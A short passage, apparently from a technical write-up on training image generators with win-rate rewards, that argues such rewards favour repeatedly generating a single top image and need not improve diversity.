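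Wang and colleagues did not measure diversity, and there is little reason to expect win rates to improve it. The lemma from Jena and colleagues doesn't strictly apply, because an image's win rate depends on the rest of its group. But an image that beats every alternative earns the highest reward in any group, so training still favours generating it more often.
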